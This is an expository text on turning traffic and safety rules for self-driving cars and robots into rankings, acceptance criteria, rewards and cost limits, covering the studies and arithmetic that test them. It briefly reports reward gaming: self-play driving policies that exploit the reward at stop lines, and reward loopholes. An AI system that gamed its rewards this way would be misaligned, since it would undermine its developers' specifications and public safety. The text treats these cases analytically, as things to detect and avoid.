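$$x \lesssim y \iff \text{for every } r \text{ with } r(x) > r(y) \text{ there is an } r' > r \text{ with } r'(x) < r'(y)$$

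If every rule has its own rank, comparing two outcomes works like putting two words in alphabetical order. The highest-ranked rule on which the outcomes differ determines which is better, and the rules below it don't matter.

In the cyclist example, one trajectory crosses the line by 0.5 metres and passes the cyclist at 1.5 metres. The other stays in the lane and passes at 0.8 metres, which is 0.7 metres short of the required clearance. The alternative to ranking the rules is a weighted sum, which multiplies each violation by a weight and adds the results. The table also includes a variant from *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021), which groups rules of equal priority into a class and ranks trajectories by their largest violation in that class, smallest first.

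| Method | Crossing the line | Staying in lane | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearance ranked above the line | No clearance violation | 0.7 m short | Cross |
| Line ranked above clearance | 0.5 m over | No line violation | Stay in lane |
| The two rules unranked | Better on clearance | Better on the line | None |
| Equal priority, largest violation decides | 0.5 | 0.7 | Cross |
| Weighted sum, line 1, clearance 1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | Cross |
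| Weighted sum, line 2, clearance 1 | 1.0 | 0.7 | Stay in lane |

With weights w_L for the line and w_C for clearance, the car crosses the line when 0.5 w_L < 0.7 w_C, so its choice reverses once w_L is more than 1.4 times w_C. An engineer who chooses a ratio of 1.3 and one who chooses 1.5 get cars that behave in opposite ways, and a traffic lawyer would learn nothing from either number. The ratio at which the choice reverses also depends on the unit of measurement. If the line rule multiplies the distance over the line by the time spent there, and the crossing lasts four seconds, the violation becomes 2.0 and the choice reverses at a ratio of 0.35.

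A ranking has no weights to tune, and a lawyer can read it, but it doesn't account for the size of each violation. If the rule about the line ranks first, a car that strays one centimetre over the line and passes the cyclist at 1.01 metres is rated worse than one that stays inside it and passes at 0.3 metres.

Weights can reproduce a ranking exactly if each rule is either kept or broken. Chang and colleagues score a run by giving each rule a weight of 2 to the power of the number of rules below it. Four rules in strict order get 8, 4, 2 and 1, so breaking the top rule adds a larger penalty than breaking the other three together. This no longer works when violations are measured by size, because whatever the fixed weights, a large enough violation of a lower rule can outweigh a violation of a higher one. This matters for reinforcement learning, where developers commonly reduce all the objectives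 to a single number.

The third option, staying behind the cyclist, affects the result more than the order of the clearance and line rules does. Covering 600 metres takes 144 seconds at 15 km/h instead of 43 seconds at 50 km/h, but the car breaks neither rule. If progress ranks below both, as it does in the default order of Chang and colleagues, the car will follow the cyclist until the solid line ends, whichever of the two ranks higher. In a similar example with an obstacle, Censi and colleagues put the rule against being blocked at the top, so their car always goes around. Anyone reviewing a rulebook should therefore compare waiting with the other options. If the progress rule ranks too low, tests will show high compliance with the other rules but long queues behind the car.

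Rankings based on fault need similar care. Censi and colleagues describe a car that must hit either an obstacle in its own lane or an oncoming vehicle in the other. If the rulebook treats collisions that are the car's fault as worse than collisions that others cause, the car stays in its lane and hits the obstacle. That seems reasonable, but under the same ranking the car would choose a fatal crash caused by somebody else over a scrape that was its own fault. The European Commission's rules for driverless vehicles give the highest priority to protecting human life, so a rulebook for Europe would have to rank harm to people above fault.

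Everything so far assumes that each trajectory has a known outcome. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) extends the method to uncertain outcomes. In its example, a car travelling at 15 m/s is 25 metres from a group of pedestrians on the pavement, one of whom might step into the road. Slowing down makes deliberate crossing more likely, because a pedestrian may think the car is giving way.

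Strict rankings of rules are awkward to use when outcomes are uncertain. Nearly every manoeuvre carries some small chance of a collision, and two manoeuvres rarely carry exactly the same chance. If the top rule is to minimise that chance, the lower rules almost never affect the choice, and a difference of one in a billion overrides the speed limit, lane keeping and passenger comfort. Developers can avoid this by treating risks below a threshold as equal, but someone then has to choose the threshold.

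### Testing an order against people's judgements

In *The Reasonable Crowd*, Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021) tested a rulebook against the judgement of ordinary drivers. They recruited 65 people online, each with more than 20,000 miles of driving experience in North America, and asked them to pick the more reasonable of two simulated drives through the same scene. The participants gave 40,560 judgements on 1,682 pairs from 92 scenes, and the researchers combined these into one verdict per pair.

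The participants often disagreed, and the median participant matched the combined verdict on 84.1 per cent of pairs. A random forest, a statistical model trained on the judgements themselves, matched it on 82.3 per cent. A rulebook of 14 rules, which experts had written without seeing the data, matched it on 78.9 per cent of the pairs it could rank and left 118 pairs unranked. The rulebook therefore comes fairly close to a typical person. But on the pairs where people agreed most strongly, the rulebook (with a small decision tree to settle the unranked pairs) was wrong about 13 per cent of the time, or on roughly 100 pairs, and differences in taste can't explain those errors.

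One such pair closely resembles the cyclist example. In one drive, the car passed much too close to a vehicle on its right. In the other, it strayed slightly onto the wrong side of the road. The rulebook ranked staying on the correct side above keeping clearance, so it rated the close pass as better, but all 14 people who judged the pair preferred the small excursion. Logistic regression, which adds up weighted violations, failed on a different pair, where the car hit either a pedestrian or another vehicle. It rated hitting the pedestrian as better, while the rulebook and 29 of 34 people favoured the collision with the vehicle. These are single cases, but they suggest a compromise in which collision rules are ranked strictly, while among the rules below them a small violation is accepted to avoid a large one. Helou and colleagues suggest learning from data how small a violation has to be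 before the car may ignore it.

The study's scenes contained no bicycles, so its results can't settle what a car should do about the cyclist. The scenes also had no traffic lights or stop signs, the other road users didn't react to the car, and the videos didn't always show clearly whether the car had hit anything.

Chang and colleagues tested a larger rulebook on the same judgements. Its 19 rules allow more than 10³⁵ orders, so they sorted the rules into seven groups, such as safety-critical rules and passenger comfort, and ranked the groups, which have only 5,040 strict orders. The default order matched people's verdicts on 80.9 per cent of pairs. Choosing a separate order for each scene raised this to about 86 per cent, though some gain was inevitable because the researchers fitted each order to the judgements used to score it. In one scene, pedestrians walked up close to the car. The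 default order ranked swerving away to restore the clearance above holding course, but most people wanted the car to hold its course because the pedestrians had caused the problem.

The wording of a rule can matter as much as its rank. When Chang and colleagues required only the centre of the car, rather than its whole outline, to stay on the correct side of the road, the preferred trajectory changed in 69 pairs. In the cyclist example, a car 1.8 metres wide that crosses the line by half a metre still has its centre 0.4 metres inside its own lane. Under the looser wording it breaks no rule, so the conflict disappears even though nobody decided that crossing is acceptable.

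One researcher, Wongpiromsarn, is an author of the original proposal and of both tests, so a replication by an independent group would be valuable.

### Finding conflicts among the stakeholders' requirements

Engineers have to find conflicting rules before they can rank them. On a factory floor, one rule might require the arm to stop and stay still while a person is in its zone, and another might require it to put down a hot part within five seconds of picking it up. These rules conflict only if someone walks in while the arm is carrying a part. A program can search for such a sequence of events, but only if its input includes the fact that a stopped arm can't put anything down. The people who write requirements leave out facts like this because they take them for granted.

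Feng, Marsso and colleagues (2024), in *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models*, used GPT-4 to suggest the missing facts and asked people to confirm them. They then used a logic program to check for conflicts, which may arise every time a rule applies or only in some situations. The program also checks for redundant rules, which follow from others, and for sets of rules so strict that the machine can't do its job.

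The clearest result was for a robot that helps people with dementia at home. A lawyer and a medical doctor worked systematically through the robot's capabilities, asking what social, legal and ethical norms implied for each, and produced 57 requirements, too many to check by hand. The program later found 24 conflicts and 12 redundancies among them, and in 22 of the conflicts, a rule led to a contradiction every time it applied. A philosopher and a psychologist used the full method, with automated checking, on the same robot and ended up with 26 requirements and no conflicts. However, across the study the checking took at least twice as long as the systematic method alone.

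These numbers are weak evidence about the size of the benefit, because different people wrote the two lists and all four were co-authors of the paper. But they show how easily requirements in a thorough list can conflict. The philosopher and the psychologist had earlier written 19 requirements for a medical phone app without guidance. Those had no conflicts but covered fewer of the app's capabilities, so a list without conflicts may just be incomplete.

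The results were less encouraging for vehicles and factories. Of the nine existing rule sets that Feng and colleagues examined, one covered cars giving way to emergency vehicles and another covered industrial robot arms working near people. The reviewers rejected 22 of the language model's 31 suggestions for these two, and the nine they accepted revealed no new problems. A newer model might do better, but people would still have to review its suggestions.

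Duplicate requirements distort a weighted sum. If a cycling group and a city both ask for 1.5 metres of clearance and an engineer enters both, the sum includes the shortfall twice. The verdict then reverses at a weight ratio of 2.8 instead of 1.4. If the rules are ranked instead, a duplicate with the same rank does not change the verdict.

When the stakeholders can agree on an exception, rewriting the conflicting rules is better than ranking them. For the hot part, they might agree that the arm stops at once and holds the part in an insulated gripper until the person leaves. Conflicts that can't be resolved this way still need a ranking.

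### How acceptance criteria are set

Ranking the rules shows which violation is worse, but not how often the machine may commit either. An acceptance criterion sets that limit: it is the level of violation or risk below which a system counts as good enough to deploy. The basic test for driverless vehicles in the EU is that they be free of unreasonable risk. The European Commission defines this as a higher overall level of risk to occupants and other road users than if a person drove the vehicle in a similar service and under similar conditions.

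The word "overall" allows one group's risk to rise if another's falls. Suppose a human-driven service causes four deaths per billion kilometres, three inside its vehicles and one outside. An automated service that causes one death inside and two outside over the same distance lowers the overall risk but doubles the danger to pedestrians and cyclists. Another clause forbids subordinating the protection of people outside the vehicle to that of people inside. An authority could cite this clause to object, but it gives no separate rate for either group. Stakeholders who care about one group should ask for a separate criterion for it.

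Clause 7.1.1 of the regulation's Annex II requires the manufacturer to define the criteria, taking into account accident data, the performance of competently and carefully driven vehicles, and the state of the art, where these are available. A footnote gives an indicative figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation for market introduction, but the manufacturer may use another measure if it can show that the result is free of unreasonable risk.

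In practice, manufacturers and authorities can choose among several kinds of criterion.

| Criterion | Where it appears | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A careful and competent human driver | UN Regulation No. 157, Britain's Automated Vehicles Act | Someone has to model that driver |
| Existing transport | The EU definition of unreasonable risk | The average includes drunk and tired drivers |
| A fixed rate per hour | The EU footnote | Rare situations disappear in the total |
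| A fixed rate per encounter | A cap on crossings per red light approached | Someone has to count the encounters |
| No tolerated violation | The EU's collision rule for valet parking | Ordinary traffic can make it unattainable |

The choice of benchmark can decide whether a vehicle passes. Suppose a system causes 0.8 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, while human drivers in comparable services cause 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ on average and careful ones cause 0.5 × 10⁻⁷. The system meets the indicative rate and does better than the average driver, but worse than a careful one. A manufacturer free to choose therefore has a reason to prefer either of the first two benchmarks.

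The careful driver resembles the reasonable person in American law. Rane explains in *Position* that American courts often judge people's conduct by what a reasonable person would have done in similar circumstances. This test suits individual events better than fleets because, unlike a rate per hour, it can show that a particular crash was avoidable.

The unit used for a violation limit has to suit the rule. If a robotaxi meets a stopped school bus once in 200 hours and illegally passes one bus in every hundred, it commits one violation in 20,000 hours. That hourly rate sounds low even though a fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving 5,000 hours a year, would commit 250 violations a year. A limit per encounter makes the problem obvious, because nobody would consider a driver careful who illegally passed one stopped school bus in a hundred. Deaths at the indicative rate also increase with fleet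 size, so 1,000 such cars would cause one death every two years and 100,000 would cause 50 a year.

A criterion of no violations works where the machine can always slow down enough to comply. The European Commission requires self-parking cars to avoid all collisions with anything that cuts in, crosses or stands in their path. At 10 km/h, a car braking at 6 m/s² stops in about 65 centimetres, so this is realistic if the car drives slowly near blind corners. On faster roads, the EU's rules state the conditions under which a vehicle must avoid a collision. Test runs without a violation don't prove that the true violation rate is zero, and showing that it is low can take a very large amount of evidence.

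There is less room for choice with factory robots, because the standards already set force limits, separation distances and failure rates. A production manager can't shorten the separation distance to speed up a cycle, because every permitted cycle has to keep that distance.

### Whether a machine may break the law a little

People who build and regulate automated vehicles disagree about whether a car may ever break a traffic rule on purpose. The EU regulation's clause on traffic rules supports the view that it may not, because the clause contains no exception for convenience. But the regulation also requires the vehicle to avoid disrupting traffic and to put human life first, and it doesn't specify what happens when these duties conflict.

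The best argument for strict legality is that legislators, rather than the companies that write the software, should decide when exceptions to traffic law are allowed. The law is made publicly, and pedestrians rely on it when they step off the kerb. A driver who breaks a rule does so once and is held responsible for it, whereas software breaks it in every car, every time the same situation arises. The company also profits from shorter trips, which gives it an incentive to allow violations. If a law is too rigid, legislators can change it for everyone.

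On the other side, Aptiv's *Structured AI and Rulebooks* argues that a car cannot always satisfy every rule of the road, because other road users are sometimes unpredictable, and that when it can't, it should behave as a safe human driver would. Aptiv has a commercial interest in the method, but the Waymo example supports the argument, since a car should cross a lane boundary if that avoids hitting someone who has fallen in front of it.

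This argument covers fewer cases than it seems to. In the cyclist example, the car could lawfully have waited, so crossing the line serves the flow of traffic, even though the wider gap protects the cyclist once the car overtakes. In the fallen rider example, the car had no time to wait. Violations for the sake of traffic flow are harder to defend because some people benefit while others bear the risk. A car that matches surrounding traffic at 60 km/h in a 50 zone saves its passengers time, but it carries 44 per cent more kinetic energy if it hits a pedestrian. Tesla's software for rolling slowly through stop signs allowed this kind of violation and led to a recall. It seems right to let a car break a rule to prevent an imminent injury, and to leave exceptions for traffic flow to legislators.

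Censi and colleagues would prefer national regulations to set the priorities after public discussion, leaving developers to settle only what remains open. Regulations currently leave much more to developers. Legislators write the traffic rules and some exceptions, the manufacturer completes the priority order and proposes the acceptance criteria, and the approval authority judges the result. An authority can find out what the manufacturer decided by asking for the complete order, including the pairs of rules left unranked, and for the trajectory the car would choose in a set of standard conflicts.

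Checking those choices on the road is harder. The EU regulation lists the start and end of an intentional lane crossing among the events a vehicle must record, but the vehicle has to store them only if they happen within 30 seconds before certain other events, such as a collision. A fleet could therefore cross solid lines around cyclists thousands of times without incident, and the required records would not show how often.

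## Training on the specification through rewards and cost limits

Once the rules have formulas, a priority order and acceptance criteria, an engineer must turn them into numbers a learning algorithm can use. The engineer can include violations in the reward, where they trade off against progress and comfort, or count them separately and cap the count. Either way, training may favour behaviour that the specification forbids. The engineer can find many of these problems with simple arithmetic before training a policy.

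### How large a penalty has to be

Suppose a car earns 1 point for reaching its destination, loses 10 for a collision and gets 0 for staying parked. If the probability of a collision is p, driving earns (1 − p) − 10p = 1 − 11p on average, so the best policy is to drive whenever p is below 1 in 11. With a penalty ten times the reward, the car would still drive if almost one trip in eleven ended in a collision.

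If the car should stay parked whenever its risk exceeds one collision in a million trips, the penalty has to be 999,999 points. A penalty that large makes learning unstable, because training estimates the average score from a sample of trips. Suppose the current policy collides once in 1,000 trips and each update uses 1,000 trips. The true average is −999, but about 37 per cent of the samples contain no collision and average +1, while others contain two and average −1,999. The number of collisions in a sample affects its average so much that the policy can learn little else from it, such as whether the car braked in good time.

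A parked car scores 0, which is much better than −999, so the policy may also learn to stay parked before it has learned to drive. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, suggest starting from a policy that already drives fairly well, or starting with a small collision penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves.

### An audit of published driving rewards

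Knox and colleagues examined the rewards in 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving. They studied ten of these closely, usually writing to the researchers for missing details, and could calculate scores for nine. A reward that fails any of the first four of their eight checks is flawed, while failing one of the last four is only a warning.

| Check | What to look for | Result |
|---|---|---|
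| Shaping | Points for a way of driving instead of an outcome | 13 of 19, and arguably 2 more |
| Preferences | The reward ranks two drives differently from people | 7 of 9 |
| Risk tolerance | The reward accepts more risk than people would | 9 of 9 |
| Loopholes | The policy gains points through unwanted behaviour | One known example |
| Missing outcomes | The reward ignores something that matters | No count |
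| Duplicates | Two terms measure the same outcome | No count |
| Trial and error | Designers adjusted the reward until the policy looked right | 8 of the 8 who described their process |
| Incomplete description | The publication omits part of the reward or the task | 9 of 10 |

For the check on preferences, Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway with a car that never leaves its parking space. Seven of the nine rewards gave the crash the higher score. This happens easily when a reward gives points for progress. If a car earns 1 point for every 10 metres of a four-kilometre trip and loses 100 for a crash, it scores 200 − 100 = 100 points by crashing halfway and 0 by staying parked.

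The third check finds the probability of success, p, at which driving and staying parked score the same. Knox and colleagues convert it to a distance:

$$\text{km per collision} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p} + 0.5\right) \times \text{length of a trip in km}$$

The 0.5 is there because the crash happens halfway through the trip. With the earlier reward of +1 and −10, p is 10/11, so on trips of 10 kilometres any car that drives more than 105 kilometres per collision is acceptable under the reward. Even under the most cautious of the nine published rewards, a policy could crash 2,000 times as often as a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17 and still be acceptable. The crash rate for drunk teenagers is a rough estimate, but it would have to be wrong by a factor of 2,000 for any of the rewards to require safer driving than theirs. One of the nine came from a racing game, so real-road standards are not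 a fair test of it.

Reward shaping adds points as hints, such as points for staying near the centre of the lane. The hints can conflict with good driving. For example, a penalty for changing lanes, which one of the publications used, discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who behaves unpredictably. To give hints safely, the designer assigns each situation a potential Φ, such as minus the distance left to the destination, and adds γΦ(next) − Φ(current) to the reward at each step, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 1, these additions cancel along the way and leave only the difference between the final and the initial potential. A car that drives in a circle therefore gains nothing from them, whereas it would keep gaining reward if it earned a point for every metre driven. If every ending has the same potential, the hints do not change which policy is best.

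*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no comprehensive method for validating driving rewards apart from these manual checks, and considered it impractical to check by hand whether a reward encourages undesired behaviour. That is a fair criticism of the check for loopholes, but comparing a parked car, a crash halfway through a trip and a completed trip takes a few minutes and would have exposed the most dangerous errors found in the audit.

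### Rewards built from formal rules

If a rule is written as a formula, engineers can use its robustness, the margin by which the car keeps or breaks the rule, as the reward. This reward changes gradually, so a gap that is one metre too short scores better than one that is two metres too short. A yes-or-no penalty would treat both gaps the same.

However, robustness is the smallest margin in a run, while reinforcement learning adds up the rewards from every step. In the earlier example of a car following another, the margins at four steps were +4.3, +1.3, −1.7 and +2.3 metres. They add up to 6.2, even though the car broke the rule at the third step. A car with a steady margin of 0.3 metres keeps the rule throughout but scores only 1.2, so training would favour the car that broke it. Engineers can correct this by counting every positive margin as zero, which gives the two cars −1.7 and 0.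 But the policy then gets no signal that it is approaching a violation.

Huang, Mair and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning*, used robustness as the reward for three German motorway rules: keep a safe distance, don't drive faster than the traffic to the left, and stay in the rightmost lane at a no-overtaking sign. The last rule is hard for a planner that plans only two seconds ahead, because a car passing a long truck may detect the sign when it no longer has room to return to the right lane. Huang and colleagues kept such a planner but trained a network to predict future robustness, which the planner used when choosing a trajectory. They trained on each rule separately for 20,000 steps, using 100 scenes from drone recordings of real traffic, and inserted the signs by hand.

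Robustness alone did not work as a reward. Fewer steps remained to collect reward near the destination, so the network assigned lower values to positions close to the goal than to those far from it. Huang and colleagues added a reward for progress, with a weight of 8, compared with 10 for the rule. This again allows a policy to trade compliance with the rule against progress.

The results are encouraging but do not show that the car broke fewer rules. The network's rating of the left lane began to drop about 70 metres before a no-overtaking sign, compared with 50 metres for the planner without learning. But the network received the distance to the sign from up to 100 metres away, while the other planner detected signs only at 50 metres, so some of the improvement may come from the earlier information. For the safe-distance rule, the network learned to predict about 90 per cent of the variation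 in scores, but accurate prediction does not imply good driving, and the average score fell from about 300 to 150 and stayed there. Huang and colleagues do not report violation rates with or without the network, and an assessor would need those first.

### Rules that depend on what happened before

A reward based only on the current situation can't express a rule about the order of events. A car that crosses the line at a stop sign at 5 km/h may have stopped two seconds earlier or may have rolled through, and its position and speed are the same in both cases. A reward machine solves this problem. It is a small automaton, a diagram of stages, that records how much of the rule the car has completed and issues a reward when the car moves from one stage to the next. A simple one for a stop sign could look like this:

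| Current stage | Event | Next stage | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approaching | The car stops just before the line | Stopped | 0 |
| Approaching | The car crosses the line | Violation | −1 |
| Stopped | The car crosses while the junction is clear | Completed | +1 |
| Stopped | The car crosses while the junction is occupied | Violation | −1 |

The policy needs the current stage as an input, along with the sensor data. Otherwise its inputs don't show whether the car has already stopped, and the car may stop twice or not at all.

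*Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (Yan, Cui and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward machine with four stages, defined by whether the car is keeping its lane or changing lanes and whether it has safe distances to the vehicles around it. In the two safe stages, the reward is the car's speed as a fraction of the desired speed. In the two unsafe stages, it is zero. All four stages depend only on the current situation, so the machine doesn't use its memory. The zero reward is also a weak deterrent, because a car that follows too closely gets the same reward as one that stands still. If following too closely for a few seconds lets the car drive faster afterwards, the policy can increase its total reward by doing so.

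In the study's simulated tests on a two-lane road where other cars sometimes forced their way in, the full system completed 92.9 per cent of runs without a collision. This fell to 87.1 per cent without the reward machine and to 38.8 per cent without the layer of networks that selects only actions that pass a safe-distance check, so the check mattered far more than the form of the reward. The cars in these "highway" tests drove at no more than 36 km/h, and the policy received the exact positions of the other cars from the simulator.

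A program can also build the automaton directly from a formula, as in *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi, 2025), which trains robots. The program finds the stages from which the task can no longer succeed. It treats the events that lead to these stages as conditions to avoid, and the other events as goals to reach. The robot earns points only at its final goal, so it rarely earns any at first. Training therefore relabels failed attempts as if the place the robot reached had been its goal. Without relabelling, the average success rate across the simulated tasks fell from 91.5 to 12.9 per cent.

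The same experiments give some evidence against relying on penalties. An older method, which subtracts 1,000 points for every step in a forbidden region, succeeded in 76 to 100 per cent of runs on tasks without such a region, but in no more than 15 per cent on tasks with one. The new method, which treats the region as a constraint, succeeded in 60 to 100 per cent of runs on tasks with a forbidden region. The regions were defined only in the formula, with no physical obstacles, so only the training signal could keep the robots out.

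Manganaris and colleagues also trained a policy to guide a UR5e robot arm to three points in a storage cabinet without entering the space taken up by the wall or the table. It succeeded in all 16 simulated runs, and the team then used it on a real arm in a cabinet that matched the simulation exactly. With only 16 runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as 17 per cent at 95 per cent confidence.

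### Training with ranked objectives

A weighted sum of rewards does not preserve a strict ranking of rules when violations vary in size. An alternative is to train a separate predictor for each rule and apply the ranking when the policy chooses an action. The policy discards actions that do clearly worse than the best one on the top rule, compares the remaining actions on the second rule, and continues down the list. Manganaris and colleagues use a two-level version, in which the robot takes the most rewarding action among those it predicts to be safe.

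Suppose a car can brake, follow the vehicle ahead or overtake, and the network predicts collision probabilities of 0.0010, 0.0011 and 0.0200. A strict ranking by collision probability selects braking, although no network can estimate probabilities precisely enough to distinguish the first two. If the engineer treats probabilities that differ by less than 0.0005 as equal, braking and following both remain, and the car follows because that makes more progress. The tolerance also needs a justification, because small added risks accumulate. A car that accepts an additional risk of 0.0005 in each of 100 decisions may raise the probability of a collision during the trip by almost 5 percentage points.

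A published ranking of rules doesn't always control the training. Huang and colleagues rank the safe-distance rule first, the no-overtaking rule second and the rule about traffic to the left third. But they train a separate network for each rule, and a planner that uses several networks combines their outputs with weights. A large enough gain on the lower rules can then outweigh a violation of the safe-distance rule. A reviewer should therefore ask where the software applies the ranking.

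### Capping violations instead of pricing them

To set a penalty, an engineer has to decide how many points a violation is worth. Few stakeholders could answer that question, but many could say how often they would tolerate a violation. A constrained Markov decision process lets the engineer use their answer directly. A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical model of the loop of states, actions and rewards. The constrained version adds a cost c, such as 1 for each time a robot arm comes too close to a person, and a limit L on its average total:

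$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\right] \le L$$

Here π is the policy and r is the reward. Manganaris and colleagues take the idea from a 1999 book by Eitan Altman.

The Lagrangian method solves this problem with a penalty whose size changes during training. The penalty per violation is called the multiplier, λ, and it usually starts at or near zero. Each round has three steps:

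1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and calculate the average cost, Ĵ.
2. Raise the multiplier if the cost exceeds the limit and lower it if the cost is below the limit: λ ← max(0, λ + η(Ĵ − L)), where η sets the size of the change.
3. Update the policy to increase the reward minus λ times the cost.

With a limit of 0.10 breaches per episode and η = 10, the first rounds might look like this:

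| Round | Breaches per episode | New multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 6.0 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 6.2 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 5.8 |

In round 4 the policy's cost is below the limit, so the multiplier falls and breaches may increase again. Because the cost can swing above and below the limit, the last policy may not meet it. Developers should choose a policy whose cost stays below the limit in new runs.

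Work on neural networks started with constrained policy optimisation, which Achiam and colleagues published in 2017. It makes only small updates that, according to an approximate calculation, will keep the policy within the cost limit. The aim is to keep the policy close to the limit throughout training, whereas with the Lagrangian method the policy may exceed the limit for many rounds before meeting it. Neither method is enough on its own for a robot that trains beside people, because the robot must not breach their protective distance even while it is learning.

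Discounting can make a cost limit much looser than it looks. With γ = 0.99 and ten steps a second, a breach 50 seconds into an episode counts as 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or less than a hundredth of a breach. A policy that commits one such breach in every episode would easily meet the limit of 0.10. Engineers should therefore check the limit on an undiscounted count, even if training used a discounted one.

Very low limits are also hard to train against because most batches may contain no violations, even when the policy exceeds the limit. Suppose the limit is one red-light crossing in 100,000 approaches and each batch contains 1,000 approaches. A policy that crosses ten times too often will still produce no crossings in about 90 per cent of batches, and each of those batches lowers the multiplier. Developers can instead cap something that happens more often and tends to precede a crossing, such as braking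 so late that the car stops within half a metre of the line. They then have to test separately whether the policy meets the real limit.

A policy trained with a cost limit can still perform badly. Yan and colleagues compared their system with a Lagrangian one, which completed 96.9 per cent of runs without a collision on a two-lane road, 57.1 per cent when merging from a ramp and 40.0 per cent when taking an exit. They may have tuned this baseline less carefully than their own system, since they had an interest in beating it. Still, the results show that performance on an easy road is a poor predictor of performance in a harder manoeuvre.

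### What an average limit allows

The limit in a constrained Markov decision process applies to an average. If a factory allows one breach of the protective distance per shift on average, a robot meets the limit with nine clean shifts and one shift with ten breaches. Workers would probably object to the tenth shift. Other kinds of limit distinguish between policies that an average treats alike:

| Policy | Average breaches per shift | Shifts with a breach | Average in the worst tenth of shifts |
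|---|---|---|---|
| Ten breaches in every tenth shift | 1 | 10% | 10 |
| One breach in every shift | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| One breach in every tenth shift | 0.1 | 10% | 1 |

All three policies meet the average limit. If the factory instead allows breaches in at most 10 per cent of shifts, the second policy fails. If it requires the worst tenth of shifts to average no more than one breach, the first policy fails. Statisticians call this average conditional value at risk. It takes more data to estimate because only one shift in ten contributes to it. If the factory allows no breach at any step, all three policies fail.

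Stricter limits usually reduce performance. Suppose a car drives past a row of parked vehicles, and people sometimes step out from between them. They are at least 15 metres ahead of the car in 99 per cent of cases and never closer than five metres. The car brakes at 6 m/s² after a quarter-second delay. It can drive at 43 km/h if it is allowed to fail to stop in time for 1 per cent of these people, but only at 23 km/h if it must stop for all of them. At the lower speed, a 600-metre street takes 94 seconds instead of 50. Even 23 km/h is slow enough only if nobody steps out closer than five metres.

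A limit on the worst step can be easier to learn than a limit on the total cost. Manganaris and colleagues trained their robots both ways. On the tasks with safety conditions, the average success rate was 75.4 per cent with a limit on the worst step and 4.6 per cent with a limit on the total cost. They explain that predicting whether a run will ever become unsafe is simpler than predicting the sum of all future costs. However, results varied a lot between tasks and training runs, and they tried only four values for the limit on the total cost.

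Their limit still applies to an average, the expected value of the worst margin. If nine runs have a worst margin of +0.2 and the tenth has −0.5, the average is +0.13, which meets a limit of zero despite the violation. When outcomes are uncertain, a specification that forbids every violation has to limit the worst margin in each run.

### Self-play driving

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes Gigaflow, a driving system trained through large-scale self-play, with copies of one policy controlling all the road users and no human examples. During training, each simulated road user gets its own random reward weights, which the policy receives as an input, so a single network learns many styles of driving. *SHRED* (2026) describes Gigaflow as one policy for vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists whose variety in behaviour comes mainly from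 such inputs.

Developers can then choose the weights after training instead of guessing them in advance. But the network has also learned to drive with weights that nobody would approve for a real road, and a wrong setting could bring that behaviour back without retraining. The authority should therefore approve the weights as part of the configuration, and engineers should test the policy with exactly those weights.

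*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) reports on policies that build on Gigaflow's ideas to drive in Tartu, Estonia. In purpose-built tests, the policies almost always turned from the correct lane and got through junctions without collisions. However, they exploited the reward at traffic-light stop lines, disregarded stop signs and relied too heavily on other vehicles to cooperate. Self-play makes this last fault likely because a policy that practises with copies of itself can merge aggressively if the copies have learned to brake. *SPACeR* (2025) describes such differences from human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using self-play policies on real roads.

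More varied training reduces collisions up to a point. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) reports at-fault collision rates for policies in simulated traffic that follows a standard driver model. The rate was 42.8 per cent after training on 10 maps, 5.8 per cent with 1,000 and 3.2 per cent with 10,000. It was 3.8 per cent with 50,000, so the extra maps no longer helped by this measure. For policies trained on 100 maps, adding half an hour of recorded human driving lowered the rate from 28.9 to 16.8 per cent, but adding three hours lowered it only to 21.8 per cent. Even a rate of 3.2 per cent is far too high for a road vehicle.

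### Robots that train on tests written by software

Researchers have also applied constrained training to vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. SafeVLA, from 2025, is an early example. To count the robot's costs, a program has to detect every unsafe event. This is easy in a simulator, which calculates every contact, but harder on a factory floor, where the robot can touch something its cameras can't see.

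*ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses coding agents, which are language models that write and run programs, to write the success test. The agents controlled up to eight two-armed robot stations. A person records a few minutes of successful and failed attempts and specifies how accurate and fast the test must be. The agent then writes a program that returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. For inserting a pin into a hole, the program combined the camera view with the depth of the pin and the force on the gripper. For fastening a zip tie, it used two camera views to avoid mistaking a failure for a success. The agents then improve the robot's policy by whatever method they choose, but they can't change the test.

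The agents reached a success rate of 99 per cent on difficult manipulation tasks, including pushing a block to a target, organising pins in a box and cutting a zip tie. But Xiao and colleagues count a run as a success if the robot completes the task within eight retries. If attempts were independent, a robot that succeeded only 40 per cent of the time would reach 99 per cent with one attempt and eight retries. They point out that the attempts are not independent, and that recovering from a failure is a useful skill. Still, retries take up production time, and each failed attempt is another chance to break a rule about contact force, which the success rate would not show.

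The robots also had hard limits on where and how they could move. Breaking one ended the attempt and counted as a failure, so the success score treated it the same as failing to insert a pin. The controller also applied a force limit to the gripper, regardless of what the policy chose. The stations ran unattended, so the experiments do not test whether such a system can keep a rule that protects a worker. If a factory adds such a rule, someone other than the agent should write the test for it and check it against recordings the agent has never seen.

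### Signs of a bad training target

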